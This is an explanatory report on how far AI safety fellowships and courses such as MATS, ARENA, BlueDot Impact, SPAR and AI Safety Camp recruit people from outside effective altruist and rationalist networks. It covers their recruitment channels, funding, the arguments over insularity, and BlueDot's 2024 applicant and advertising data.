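# How far AI safety fellowships and courses recruit beyond effective altruist and rationalist networks

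## The programmes, the networks they grew from, and what counts as an outsider

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, through technical research and work on policy and governance. Many newcomers enter the field through short fellowships and courses run by non-profits. Five of the best known are MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. All five have links to two older communities: effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good, and the rationalist community, a network around the online forum LessWrong.

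Critics, some of them inside the field, say the programmes recruit mainly from the effective altruist and rationalist communities and send people back into the same circle of employers, funders and friends. If they are right, the field may be growing without much broadening its range of ideas and contacts.

Whether the charge holds depends a good deal on who counts as coming from outside, which is less obvious than it sounds.

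### The five programmes

MATS is a research fellowship with individual supervision. Its name once stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the winter 2027 round lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley or London. It pays a stipend of $19,200 and also covers housing, travel and weekday meals. Applicants first choose among seven broad research areas, and those who pass then apply to streams, each run by a mentor or small group of mentors who choose and supervise their own fellows. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

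MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants. It says they should already be familiar with models of AI risk, but it does not require earlier experience in AI safety. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows "over the last four years", which implies that it started in about 2021 or 2022. In its call for winter 2027, it reported 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. The numbers should keep rising, since MATS is moving to three cohorts a year and added its first autumn cohort, which lasts ten weeks, in September 2026.

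ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering. Its ninth round opened in London on 5 October 2026 and runs to 6 November, with an optional first week on the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on the internals of language models, reinforcement learning and model evaluation, and finish with a one-week project. ARENA planned for around 30 people, the same number as in the seventh round in January. If the eighth round was the same size, that makes roughly 90 places in 2026. ARENA covers travel, visas, accommodation and food but pays no stipend, so participants give up a month's income. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and sit an interview, and they need a working knowledge of Python and some university mathematics.

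BlueDot Impact, which operates on a much larger scale, teaches free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity to cohorts of participants. According to its *About us* page, it began with reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and was founded in 2022, when 400 people took its first AI safety course. It says it has now trained more than 10,000 people, has a staff of 20 and has raised $71 million. It moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026, and has added in-person programmes and $12.6 million in grants, some of them for people changing careers. Its yearly figures (900 people in 2023, 3,500 in 2024) imply that around half of its participants, or more, joined after 2024, so findings about its early cohorts may not describe current ones well.

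SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, asks participants to work remotely on a project with a mentor for 5–20 hours a week over three months. Its largest round, in spring 2026, offered more than 130 projects on subjects from the evaluation of AI systems to biosecurity and the welfare of AIs. The round before, in autumn 2025, had just over 80 projects and expected to take more than 200 mentees; at the same ratio, the spring round would have more than 300. The listing *Mentor*, on the opportunities board of effectivealtruism.org, describes SPAR as volunteer research. Mentees use their evenings and weekends, but they can keep a job or continue a degree. SPAR began as a scheme for students, which it described as the work of groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. Kairos, a field-building organisation (one that works to increase the number and skill of people in a field),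 took it over from the spring 2025 round.

AI Safety Camp is the oldest of the five. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* index lists an organiser's June 2018 report on the first camp. The 11th edition ran online from January to April 2026, with small teams working on projects the organisers had approved. Project leads propose a project, read the applications and pick their own teammates, according to AI Safety Camp's invitation to leads. The 10th edition drew 405 applications for 32 projects. In the fundraising appeal that followed, AI Safety Camp estimated it could run 25 projects on $40,000 of new money and about $21,000 of savings, which is close to what MATS now pays three fellows in stipends. Team members would get $1,000 each and leads $1,500 only if the appeal reached its highest target.

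People also move from one of these programmes to another. MATS advises would-be applicants to take part in SPAR or ARENA first. ARENA advertises that some of its alumni have gone on to MATS, and it teaches in the same London building where BlueDot has had an office. Tristan Williams, who led a project at AI Safety Camp, wrote in support of its appeal that the camp gives a start to "well-read-but-not-experienced" people, who can then try for something like SPAR. This movement complicates any count of outsiders, because the result depends on when people are asked. Someone who knew nobody in the field when she signed up for a BlueDot course may know dozens of people in it by the time she applies to MATS, and would probably no longer count as an outsider.

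### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Effective altruism (EA) took shape in Oxford around 2010. Its early supporters concentrated on global poverty and asked which charities did the most good per pound. Many later turned to animal welfare and to risks that could end or cripple civilisation, including AI. The movement has a forum, local and university groups, a conference series, career services and some wealthy donors. Some people work in it full-time, while others are only curious about it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counted 58,000 people at the outermost level of engagement in 2025, up from 47,000 in 2024. People at that level have taken some active step to learn about EA, possibly only once, and one of the measures is viewing three pages of a website. It is debatable whether such a weak tie should stop someone from counting as an outsider, and surveys seldom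 record ties in enough detail to settle this.

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and the essays on clear reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, began publishing in the 2000s. Yudkowsky also argued, long before most computer scientists took up the subject, that a machine much smarter than people would be dangerous by default. Many of AI safety's arguments and much of its vocabulary first developed on LessWrong, and later on its technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The community is strongest in and around Berkeley. It shares many members with EA, though many people in one have little enthusiasm for the other. The insularity charge refers to these two older networks, including their forums, groups, conferences and career services.

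Some programmes grew more directly out of these networks than others. BlueDot Impact's founding announcement, posted on the EA Forum, introduced it as the team behind earlier courses on AGI safety and on alternative proteins, which have little in common except that effective altruists care about both. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) AI Safety Camp has received money from funders with ties to both networks. In 2021 it received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, and it later got $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has long backed rationalist projects. As the organisers understood it, the Fund made no larger grant partly because Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to EA (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had stopped funding the rationalist community.

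SPAR is linked to EA through student groups and EA's own opportunities board. The evidence for MATS and ARENA is weaker and concerns where they look for people. Both post their calls for applications on LessWrong and the EA Forum. MATS also refers prospective applicants to LessWrong for feedback on their ideas, to 80,000 Hours for career advice and to the EA Opportunities Board for jobs. One of ARENA's four stated goals is to integrate participants with the existing AI safety community.

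These origins make it plausible that the programmes recruit mainly from effective altruist and rationalist networks, but they don't prove it. A programme can advertise on one of those networks' forums and still fill most of its places from elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "outside"

People who say that a programme reaches outsiders may have any of these in mind:

- The recruit is new to AI safety and has never studied it or worked on it.
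- The recruit has no ties to the older networks: no history on the forums, in the groups, at the conferences or with the career services.
- The recruit comes from a profession, discipline or country that the field has drawn on very little.

The programmes' own descriptions tend to blur the difference between people from other professions or places and people from outside EA and rationalist networks. In its winter 2027 call, MATS promises to look for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", such as technical researchers without experience in machine learning and policy professionals from fields like national security or nuclear policy. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a later funding appeal, Remmelt Ellen makes a similar case for the camp by pointing to newcomers from law and hardware design, and from places such as India. These are real kinds of breadth, but a nuclear policy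 analyst may have gone to EA conferences for a decade, and a hardware designer in Bangalore may run the local LessWrong meetup.

The insularity charge is about ties to the older networks, so for testing it, an outsider is anyone who had no such ties before applying, whatever their job or knowledge of AI. Three invented but ordinary applicants show how much the meanings of "outsider" can differ.

Suppose a software engineer has read LessWrong for years but has never worked on AI safety. A programme could honestly report him as a career changer who is new to the work. By his ties, however, he is an insider, and he already knows the arguments about AI risk that some programmes expect applicants to know. This is less certain if he has only read the site, without posting or meeting anyone. Critics who worry about shared assumptions should count him as a clear insider, but those who worry about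 jobs passing between friends should not, because he has no friends there yet.

A civil servant who found a free course through a search engine is an outsider on the first two meanings. Whether her profession also makes her one depends on the course. Civil servants are unusual in a neural networks bootcamp, but they are close to the intended students for a course on AI governance. A programme that teaches both could report her as evidence of professional breadth or leave her out, depending on which course it used for comparison.

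The third applicant is a doctoral student who found 80,000 Hours through an advertisement and later applied for a fellowship. He had never worked on AI safety, and his discipline may or may not be common in the field. Whether he had ties to the older networks depends on whether 80,000 Hours counts as part of them.

### Why 80,000 Hours is hard to classify

80,000 Hours is a non-profit career service with a website, a podcast, a job board and advising calls. Since early 2025 it has focused mainly on helping people work on the arrival of AGI. It is historically an EA organisation. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it had separated from Effective Ventures, a parent body for EA projects, in April 2025. It also reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important for getting involved in EA, more than named anything else.

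80,000 Hours has worked harder than most organisations in the effective altruist and rationalist networks to reach people who had never heard of it. It spent $2.65 million on marketing in 2022, up from about $120,000 in 2021. This included $1.04 million on free books for new newsletter subscribers, $910,000 on sponsored placements with online creators and $338,000 on digital advertisements. The newsletter gained 167,000 subscribers in 2022, compared with 30,000 the year before.

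The campaign's stated aim was to win subscribers who were new to the organisation's ideas, which is close to, but weaker than, recruiting people with no EA ties. Most of the advertisements targeted students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities rather than a cross-section of the public. The head of marketing admitted worrying about "entrenching demographic & ideological homogeneity in EA", because the audiences most likely to sign up had often resembled the existing community. Science and engineering channels on YouTube, for instance, worked well but had heavily male audiences. By nearly all the organisation's measures, however, the people the campaign brought in were less inclined towards its advice than those who had found it unprompted, which is roughly what one would expect if the campaign had reached beyond the existing community.

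Someone who discovers 80,000 Hours as a stranger may acquire ties to EA before applying to a programme. The organisation estimates that people who change career do so about two years, on average, after first hearing of it, and many of them get involved in EA in the meantime. The doctoral student may have clicked on an advertisement as a stranger, chosen one of three free books (each by a founder of EA or a member of 80,000 Hours), read the newsletter for two years and gone to a conference before he saw an application form. Or he may have found the fellowship directly on the job board, since 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 includes MATS among the board's placements. The first route would give him ties by the time he applied, so the strict definition would rule him out, while the second would give him only one weak tie. His answer to "How did you hear of the programme?" would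 be the same either way, so that question alone can't distinguish the two routes.

80,000 Hours' newsletter had 562,535 subscribers at the end of 2024, about twice as many as two years earlier, and its website had 6.6 million visits that year. Funders close to EA paid for some of this growth. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* records a further $2.7 million for marketing in February 2025, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Later that year, 80,000 Hours concluded that its paid advertising was not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, while keeping the free books and putting more into video. Subscriber growth slowed in the second half of 2025, and visits to the site fell. Given the two-year lag, people who first encountered 80,000 Hours through the big campaigns should still be applying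 in 2026 and 2027, but fewer should follow unless the videos make up the difference.

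## Four views on whether the programmes reach outsiders, and whether they should

The programmes have grown, but people in and around the field disagree about whether the newcomers come from outside the older networks, and whether more of them should. Some see the programmes as ordinary professional gateways, open to anyone with the skills. Critics think the programmes admit more kinds of people but produce graduates with the same outlook. Some insiders defend narrow recruitment as the right choice, while others want wider recruitment and think the field is pursuing it badly. Few people hold only one of these views, and Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, has offered arguments for three of them.

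### Open professional gateways

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 over a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. By then BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, estimate that in 2026 programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows and about 300 for other kinds of work.

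People who see the programmes as gateways think that growth on this scale has changed how the programmes select applicants. In the discussion under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd wrote that more and more MATS mentors look mainly for the ability to do research, usually in machine learning, and care less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, a change he welcomes. If he is right about the change, a strong machine-learning researcher who has never read LessWrong should have nearly as good a chance as one who has. 80,000 Hours adds that new programmes can open new kinds of work. The Tarbell Fellowship, for example, trains writers to cover AI and supports them while they work in newsrooms, so a reporter can enter the field without competing for research posts.

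How people first encounter AI safety may also have changed. Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds much of this training. In her view, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and it is now more common to encounter it directly (Bergal 2026, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*). That would make sense after three years of constant AI news.

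The programmes' size alone doesn't show that they reach outsiders. The 2,300 fellows expected in 2026 equal about 4% of the number of people CEA counts at its loosest level of engagement, so the older networks could in principle fill every place. Similarly, the figure of 1,000 BlueDot alumni in full-time roles doesn't show how many had ties to those networks before the course, or would have found the same work without it.

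Bergal's remark about the change since 2023 is an impression. The survey she cites was done in 2023, when her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. A university group appeared in 25% of the answers, 80,000 Hours in 20%, EA conferences in 12% and Yudkowsky's writing in 11%. MATS and the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, a forerunner of BlueDot's, each appeared in only 2%. Bergal warns that her team found respondents partly through the organisations it was asking about, and that the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022. The survey is decent evidence that the older networks shaped an earlier generation of the field, but it can't show who has joined since.

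### A wider intake with the same outlook

The fullest academic statement of the critics' case is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for research on technology policy. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and existential risk (threats such as human extinction) have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". By this they mean a community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

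They open with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She then takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading the safety papers that forum members post. She may have started as a complete outsider, but the same community has supplied her reading, her friends and her idea of a good career. Ahmed took the argument further on a podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, whose hosts summarise her as saying that the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency.

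Training fellowships are not among the four activities, and the student is hypothetical, so the study describes a mechanism without measuring how many fellows pass through it. Applied to the programmes, the argument needs four premises:

1. Most applicants find the programmes through the older networks.
2. The people who select applicants favour those who already share the networks' assumptions or contacts.
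3. Recruits who arrive without those assumptions pick them up during the programme and in the social life around it.
4. The funders and employers who shape what recruits do next belong largely to the same networks.

If all four hold, a cohort could include nurses, lawyers and people from thirty countries and still come out thinking much alike.

There is good evidence for the first premise, though some of it is old. In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack workspaces, on the job boards of 80,000 Hours and AGI Safety Fundamentals, and on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Its scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA communities", according to Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). Student groups are another route. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that the number of AI safety groups at universities rose within a few years from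 almost none to about 70, many of which grew out of EA groups. The EA opportunities board still carries Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, a scheme for students who run such groups, and lists more engagement with EA among the fellowship's routes to impact. EA clubs also still use AI safety to recruit. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a 34th Street Magazine article about students who want to rescue humanity from AI, features the revived club at the University of Pennsylvania.

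One common argument for recruiting also favours people the recruiter already knows. Bergal argues for field-building by comparing one's own career with that of an equally talented friend whom one persuades to join. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post, calls this sort of reasoning the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and describes it as the hope of bringing in two other people "like me". People who recruit their friends will mostly recruit within their existing networks.

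The best reply is that the evidence is out of date. If newcomers now learn of AI risk from the news, or find a course through a search engine, what MATS said about its scholars in 2023 may no longer describe the people any programme admits. A student group that began inside EA can also move beyond it.

On selection, the critics can cite Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, Dovetail. He told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that taking someone he already knew was "just so much easier" because he would have to vet a stranger from scratch. In 2023, MATS also wanted applicants to know roughly what AGI Safety Fundamentals taught and to engage seriously with hard questions about AI safety on the application form.

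But anyone can read a free syllabus, so testing applicants' knowledge doesn't test whether they have ties to effective altruist or rationalist networks. Altair was also hiring for his own small team. This reply is weaker for programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp, where individual mentors or project leads choose their own people. A mentor with a hundred applications for two places may well save time by choosing someone whose name they recognise.

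The third premise concerns what happens after admission. Transformer describes a Bay Area scene in which funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings, and almost every safety researcher has close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a personal account, suggests how such a community can draw people in. The writer, then a first-year at Columbia, had heard that the EA club was a cult, but was fascinated by what a friend brought back each week from its introductory fellowship. The writer joined, felt at home at once ("I felt like I found my people"), and later became disillusioned. This is one student's experience of an EA fellowship rather than an AI safety programme, but it's easy to imagine the same thing happening in a three-month residency in Berkeley.

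MATS has tried to get scholars to think for themselves. Kidd wrote that it told them to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' mental models, invited speakers with opposing views, and housed scholars from different streams together. A month into the residential phase, scholars also had to write down which threat they were working on and why their project would help. Agreement isn't necessarily a sign of social pressure, since people who study a subject closely often come to agree with their teachers, and sometimes the arguments are good. To tell persuasion from social pressure, somebody would need to ask fellows for their views before they start, when they finish, and some years later, once their friends and salary no longer come from the field.

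The programmes' links to effective altruism are easiest to document in their funding. Transformer reports that "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors" funds MATS and ARENA. Bergal says her team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, and names MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and CEA among the organisations it has funded. Policy fellowships have similar backing. The Horizon Institute, which has placed fellows in US government offices, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

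Defenders can answer that few others wanted to provide funding, since federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Organisations with the same funder also don't always agree. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, published the criticism.

Some insiders share the worry. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, that included a question about the community's mistakes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* summarises their biggest complaints as overly theoretical argument and insularity. Insularity may already be harming the research. In Transformer's earlier article, researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, ignore the mainstream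 conferences and reinvent methods published long ago.

### Narrow on purpose

An influential memo of 2022 argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field. Kidd's 2023 post was a reply to worries of this kind, and much of it amounted to saying that MATS was not a mass movement. MATS advertised where people already cared about catastrophic risk, and it set out to be less attractive than comparable programmes in the AI industry. It paid much less than an industry internship would have paid its median scholar, set a demanding application and required background knowledge. (ARENA, too, has chosen to keep its advertising narrow.)

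Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, has since made a harsher case. He was answering Kidd's 2025 essay, which called for more founders and field-builders so that the field could grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years. Put together, the case for narrow recruitment runs like this:

1. Good mentors and jobs are scarce, so most extra recruits will end up with neither.
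2. The skills that safety programmes teach also serve general AI development, so a recruit who doesn't care about the risk may add to it.
3. Fast growth lowers standards, and later screening can't fully restore them.
4. People from the older networks are more likely to understand the risk and to care about it.

It follows, on this view, that programmes should recruit mainly where that concern is already common.

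Mentors may be getting less scarce, at least in number. Kidd reported that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, so either it has more willing mentors than it can use or it considers many of them unsuitable. Jobs look scarcer, since the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold a year. Even if both mentors and jobs are scarce, that is a reason to offer few places, but not to fill them from one community, since even a small cohort can be recruited from outside it.

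A newer version of the scarcity argument is about time. In the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's essay, one commenter, who expects AI to surpass the best human experts in 2028, would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. Another replied that most of the field's impact doesn't come from research, and that newcomers can use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge. Short timelines seem a fair argument against recruiting beginners, but they might favour outsiders with fifteen years' experience over inexperienced insiders.

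Recruiting for AI safety can also speed up AI development, as a commenter on Kidd's essay described. The commenter had helped to recruit people at workshops from 2018 to 2020 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The recruiter's clearest effect was on a participant with no interest in AI safety, who left a job outside machine learning and went to OpenAI to make its systems more capable. Kidd replied that, by his estimate, only about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. In a 2023 post, he had argued that most scholars would have gone into AI anyway, since the median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject. He also guessed that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers. That ratio carries little weight, because the post gives only a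 rough rationale for it.

A better reply is that ties to the older networks have been poor protection against this danger. According to Transformer, Bostrom's warnings in *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Transformer also quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, who asked people to imagine that the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people deeply worried about climate change. If people who cared about AI risk started some of the companies now racing to build AI, a recruiter can't assume that applicants who care about AI risk are safe to train.

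Whether standards have fallen is harder to judge. Habryka thinks the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. Kidd called that claim incorrect and said mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen as the acceptance rate fell from 33% to 4.3%. The falling acceptance rate did not reassure Habryka, who worried that prestige attracts people who are good at getting in. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS rounds thought quality had slipped slightly, although the earlier round had more very weak participants. In the later round, they met a few people who had apparently never thought about existential risk, but most were seriously concerned about it.

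All this evidence comes from two interested parties and one fellow. Kidd largely agreed with Habryka that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill, so much of their disagreement is about what makes a good fellow. Habryka's complaint also supports the opposite side, because if he is right that many fellows have barely thought about existential risk, MATS has probably been recruiting well beyond LessWrong.

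The fourth premise may be true on average, but a programme can check for concern directly. The participant who had attended both rounds suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on questions such as why training might make an AI seek power. Another commenter, who mentors at MATS, didn't think caring about existential risk was the right measure for technical researchers, and preferred people who badly want to understand how intelligence works. Someone with no ties to effective altruist or rationalist networks could have either quality. But a test full of the field's vocabulary would still favour people who had spent years on the forums.

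Kidd has moved some way from the narrow approach. MATS advertised its summer 2023 round through a Twitter post and a mention by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Kidd expected this to bring somewhat weaker applicants but had not seen a massive influx. In 2025 he wrote that "most smart people are outside the AI safety ecosystem" and that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution.

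### Wider reach, badly aimed

Others agree that the field should recruit more widely but think it keeps expanding to the wrong groups. They most often cite experienced people as the group it overlooks. In 2023 about 10% of MATS scholars were postdoctoral researchers, and Kidd wanted more. He admitted that MATS's advertising relied on the rest of the field to reach senior researchers, and that the rest of the field didn't seem to be reaching them.

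The figures for non-research work are no better. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train nearly seven research fellows in 2026 for every fellow of any other kind. At IAPS, an AI policy institute, one round of a three-month policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run it drew only a few qualified ones. Plenty of people want to enter the field, but too few of them want to manage or organise it, or know how to.

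Some people who want to join also find no role that suits them. In the discussion of Kidd's essay, a self-described atypical MATS applicant (no doctorate, no coding skills, not early in a career, new to AI) recalled struggling to find a mentor who wanted someone to think and write, because most seemed to want a specific hypothesis tested. The applicant was unsure about applying at all, and acceptance rates don't include people who are put off before they apply.

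Geography is another gap. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) put policy work in "many important but currently neglected countries" first on a list of things that Coefficient Giving would like to fund, and said the main obstacle was that funders weren't receiving promising applications. Organisers of local groups suggest local courses as a remedy, but say that people who propose one in their own city are often told to send everyone to BlueDot instead. A student may trust a friend's group more than a website, and an organiser in Brussels will know which offices there are hiring. But most technical work on AI safety is the same everywhere, so a good online course may serve a newcomer in Budapest just as well.

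Transformer's *normies* article reports that the field has few women, particularly in technical roles, and few people whom AI already affects directly, such as new graduates who can't find work and content moderators in Nairobi. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, co-founded an accelerator for people who make online content about AI safety because he thought the field was bad at talking to anyone outside it. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that it would let more popular causes crowd out existential risk and would damage the field's reputation for expertise. His objection is strong against mass campaigning but much weaker against, for example, admitting more mid-career civil servants to a governance course.

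Not all of the proposed remedies would satisfy the critics of the field's shared outlook, since a new local group in Nairobi or Jakarta could well start inside an EA group, as many others have.

### Five questions of fact

Much of the disagreement is about five questions that evidence could answer. In the table, "insiders" again means people with earlier ties to the older networks.

| Question | Open gateways | Same outlook | Narrow on purpose | Badly aimed |
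|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do applicants hear of the programmes? | Increasingly through general routes such as search engines, advertisements and the news | Mostly through the older networks' forums, groups and careers services | Good applicants come mostly through those networks; wide advertising brings weaker ones | Through more routes than before, but few that reach senior people or neglected countries |
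| Whom does admission favour? | People with the right skills, whatever their ties | Insiders, even over equally skilled outsiders | People who understand the risk, many of them insiders | Junior researchers, over managers and people with unusual careers |
| Who ends up in the cohorts? | Many outsiders | People of varied professions and countries, but mostly insiders | Mostly insiders, unless growth has lowered the bar | Some outsiders, but mostly young and from a few countries |
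| Do outsiders do as well? | Yes, if they have the same skills | Yes, if they adopt the outlook | Less well on average, with more of them moving into general AI development | Yes, and experienced ones may do better if the programme suits them |
| Where do alumni go? | To many kinds of employer | To the same circle, or elsewhere with the same outlook | Into safety work if they are insiders, less reliably if they are not | Mostly into junior research posts, while other gaps stay open |

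Critics of the field's outlook and defenders of narrow recruitment expect similar answers to the first three questions, but they disagree about whether those answers are bad. Figures on advertising and admissions therefore can't settle their argument. The fourth question matters more, because if outsiders do as well as insiders and stay in safety work, the case for recruiting narrowly is much weaker.

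Critics could read either pattern of alumni employment as support for their view. If alumni join the same few employers, that looks like a closed network. If they spread through companies, universities and governments, Ahmed and colleagues would take it as a sign of the community's growing influence, since they argue that this dispersal is how its ideas keep reaching the wider debate. A more hopeful reading is that these alumni bring new ideas and contacts back into the field. Choosing between the two readings requires more than lists of employers. It requires knowing whom alumni work with and whether their views have changed since they finished.

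## How applicants hear about the programmes

Critics expect most applicants to hear of the programmes through effective altruist and rationalist networks, while people who see the programmes as open gateways expect a growing share to hear of them through search engines, advertisements and the news. BlueDot asks about this on its application form and seems to be the only one of the five to have published the answers in any detail, though those answers are more than two years old. For the other four, most of the evidence is about where they advertise.

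### BlueDot's applicants in March 2024

In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones (2024) sorted applicants' answers about how they heard of BlueDot's course into rough categories. About 51% of applicants, and about 60% of those accepted, came on someone's recommendation.

Jones breaks down only the 60%. The EA community, broadly defined, had recommended the course to 20% of accepted participants. Another 20% came from what he calls "generic referrals", which he doesn't trace to any particular community or organisation. 80,000 Hours accounted for 15%, through its website or its careers advisers. The last 5% came from MATS, the research centre GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students, and two makers of online videos, Rational Animations and Rob Miles.

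Search engines brought a further 8%. That leaves about 32% of accepted participants from sources for which Jones gives no share. LinkedIn advertisements belong here, and LessWrong may too, since BlueDot tracked it as a source but Jones doesn't name it among the referrers. How many people came through the older networks therefore depends on which sources one is willing to count:

| Sources counted as network channels | Share of accepted participants |
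|---|---|
| The EA community only | 20% |
| Also 80,000 Hours | 35% |
| Also the mixed group of programmes and video makers | 40% |
| Also every unspecified referral | 60% |
| Also every source without a published share | 92% |

Counting only channels that can be identified, the best estimate is 35–40%. The 5 percentage points in that range are hard to classify because MATS has clear links to the older networks, while someone who watches Rational Animations may never have heard of EA. A reader who considers 80,000 Hours a public careers website could put the figure as low as 20%. The last row is only an upper limit, since some of the people it counts clicked on advertisements, but the true figure is quite possibly well above 40%.

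The total for the older networks depends heavily on the unspecified referrals. An applicant who writes "a friend told me" would presumably go into this category whether the friend runs an EA group or is a colleague at a bank. These friends probably include more outsiders than the referrers whom Jones could identify, because EA and 80,000 Hours are recognisable names to put on a form and a colleague's name usually isn't. If half of the unspecified referrals came from people in the older networks, the total would be 45–50%.

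The breakdown also describes the people BlueDot accepted rather than everyone who applied. BlueDot accepted an unusually high proportion of the people 80,000 Hours sent, so 80,000 Hours must have supplied less than 15% of applications. It accepted an unusually low proportion of those who came through LinkedIn advertisements, so the advertisements' share of applications must have been higher than their share of participants. The older networks' share of applicants was therefore probably a little below their share of participants, though Jones gives no figure for it.

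Some of the people who arrive from Google will be long-time readers of LessWrong, and others may only have typed in a name that a friend mentioned, even though search looks like the most open route. BlueDot worked on this route by improving its website early in 2024, after which clicks from Google's search results rose by 174%. Jones thinks the new site helped, but he adds that BlueDot was also running more courses and that interest in AI safety was growing. One participant told BlueDot that they had read the curriculum and most of the website, then searched for BlueDot's name and found a Reddit thread that spoke well of it. A person like that could give several honest answers when asked where they heard of the course.

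Jones concluded that BlueDot should put much more effort into referrals. He suggested getting to know the people who recommend the course, asking them to name promising candidates, and encouraging graduates to post their projects and certificates on social media. Referrals are a cheap way to find good applicants, but people mostly recommend courses to people they know, so the plan would reach new circles only as fast as people from those circles completed BlueDot's courses.

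### Paying to reach strangers

Advertising can reach applicants without relying on personal connections. In March 2024 BlueDot Impact advertised a course on LinkedIn, but the ads brought in so few participants that Jones could not say whether they were worth the money. For the June 2024 round of the same course, BlueDot compared ads on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit, Blind (an anonymous forum for employees) and DEV (a site for programmers). The ads on Blind and DEV were expensive and produced no good applications.

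LinkedIn allowed the most precise targeting, and BlueDot set up six audiences there. Four were defined by occupation: machine-learning professionals, software engineers with some machine-learning skills, other technology workers interested in AI and open to a new job, and machine-learning academics. The fifth was staff at particular AI organisations, including the leading AI companies, and the sixth was people who had already engaged with BlueDot on LinkedIn.

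The four advertising audiences defined by occupation probably consisted mostly of people with no ties to effective altruism, because there are far more software engineers than effective altruists. The other two were more likely to include people who already knew the field, and people in the sixth already knew BlueDot itself. All six were narrow in profession and country, because BlueDot aimed its advertisements at people like its typical participant on this course, a working professional with a computing background in a rich English-speaking country, usually Britain or the United States. BlueDot could therefore recruit people from outside the existing networks without much widening the range of professions and countries.

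BlueDot chose not to advertise to university students, although they were much cheaper to reach. Its undergraduates had attended less and submitted weaker projects, and it reasoned that they were more likely to have other ways to learn about the subject, such as university groups. Many of those groups grew out of EA groups, so the decision left more student recruitment to organisations close to effective altruist and rationalist networks.

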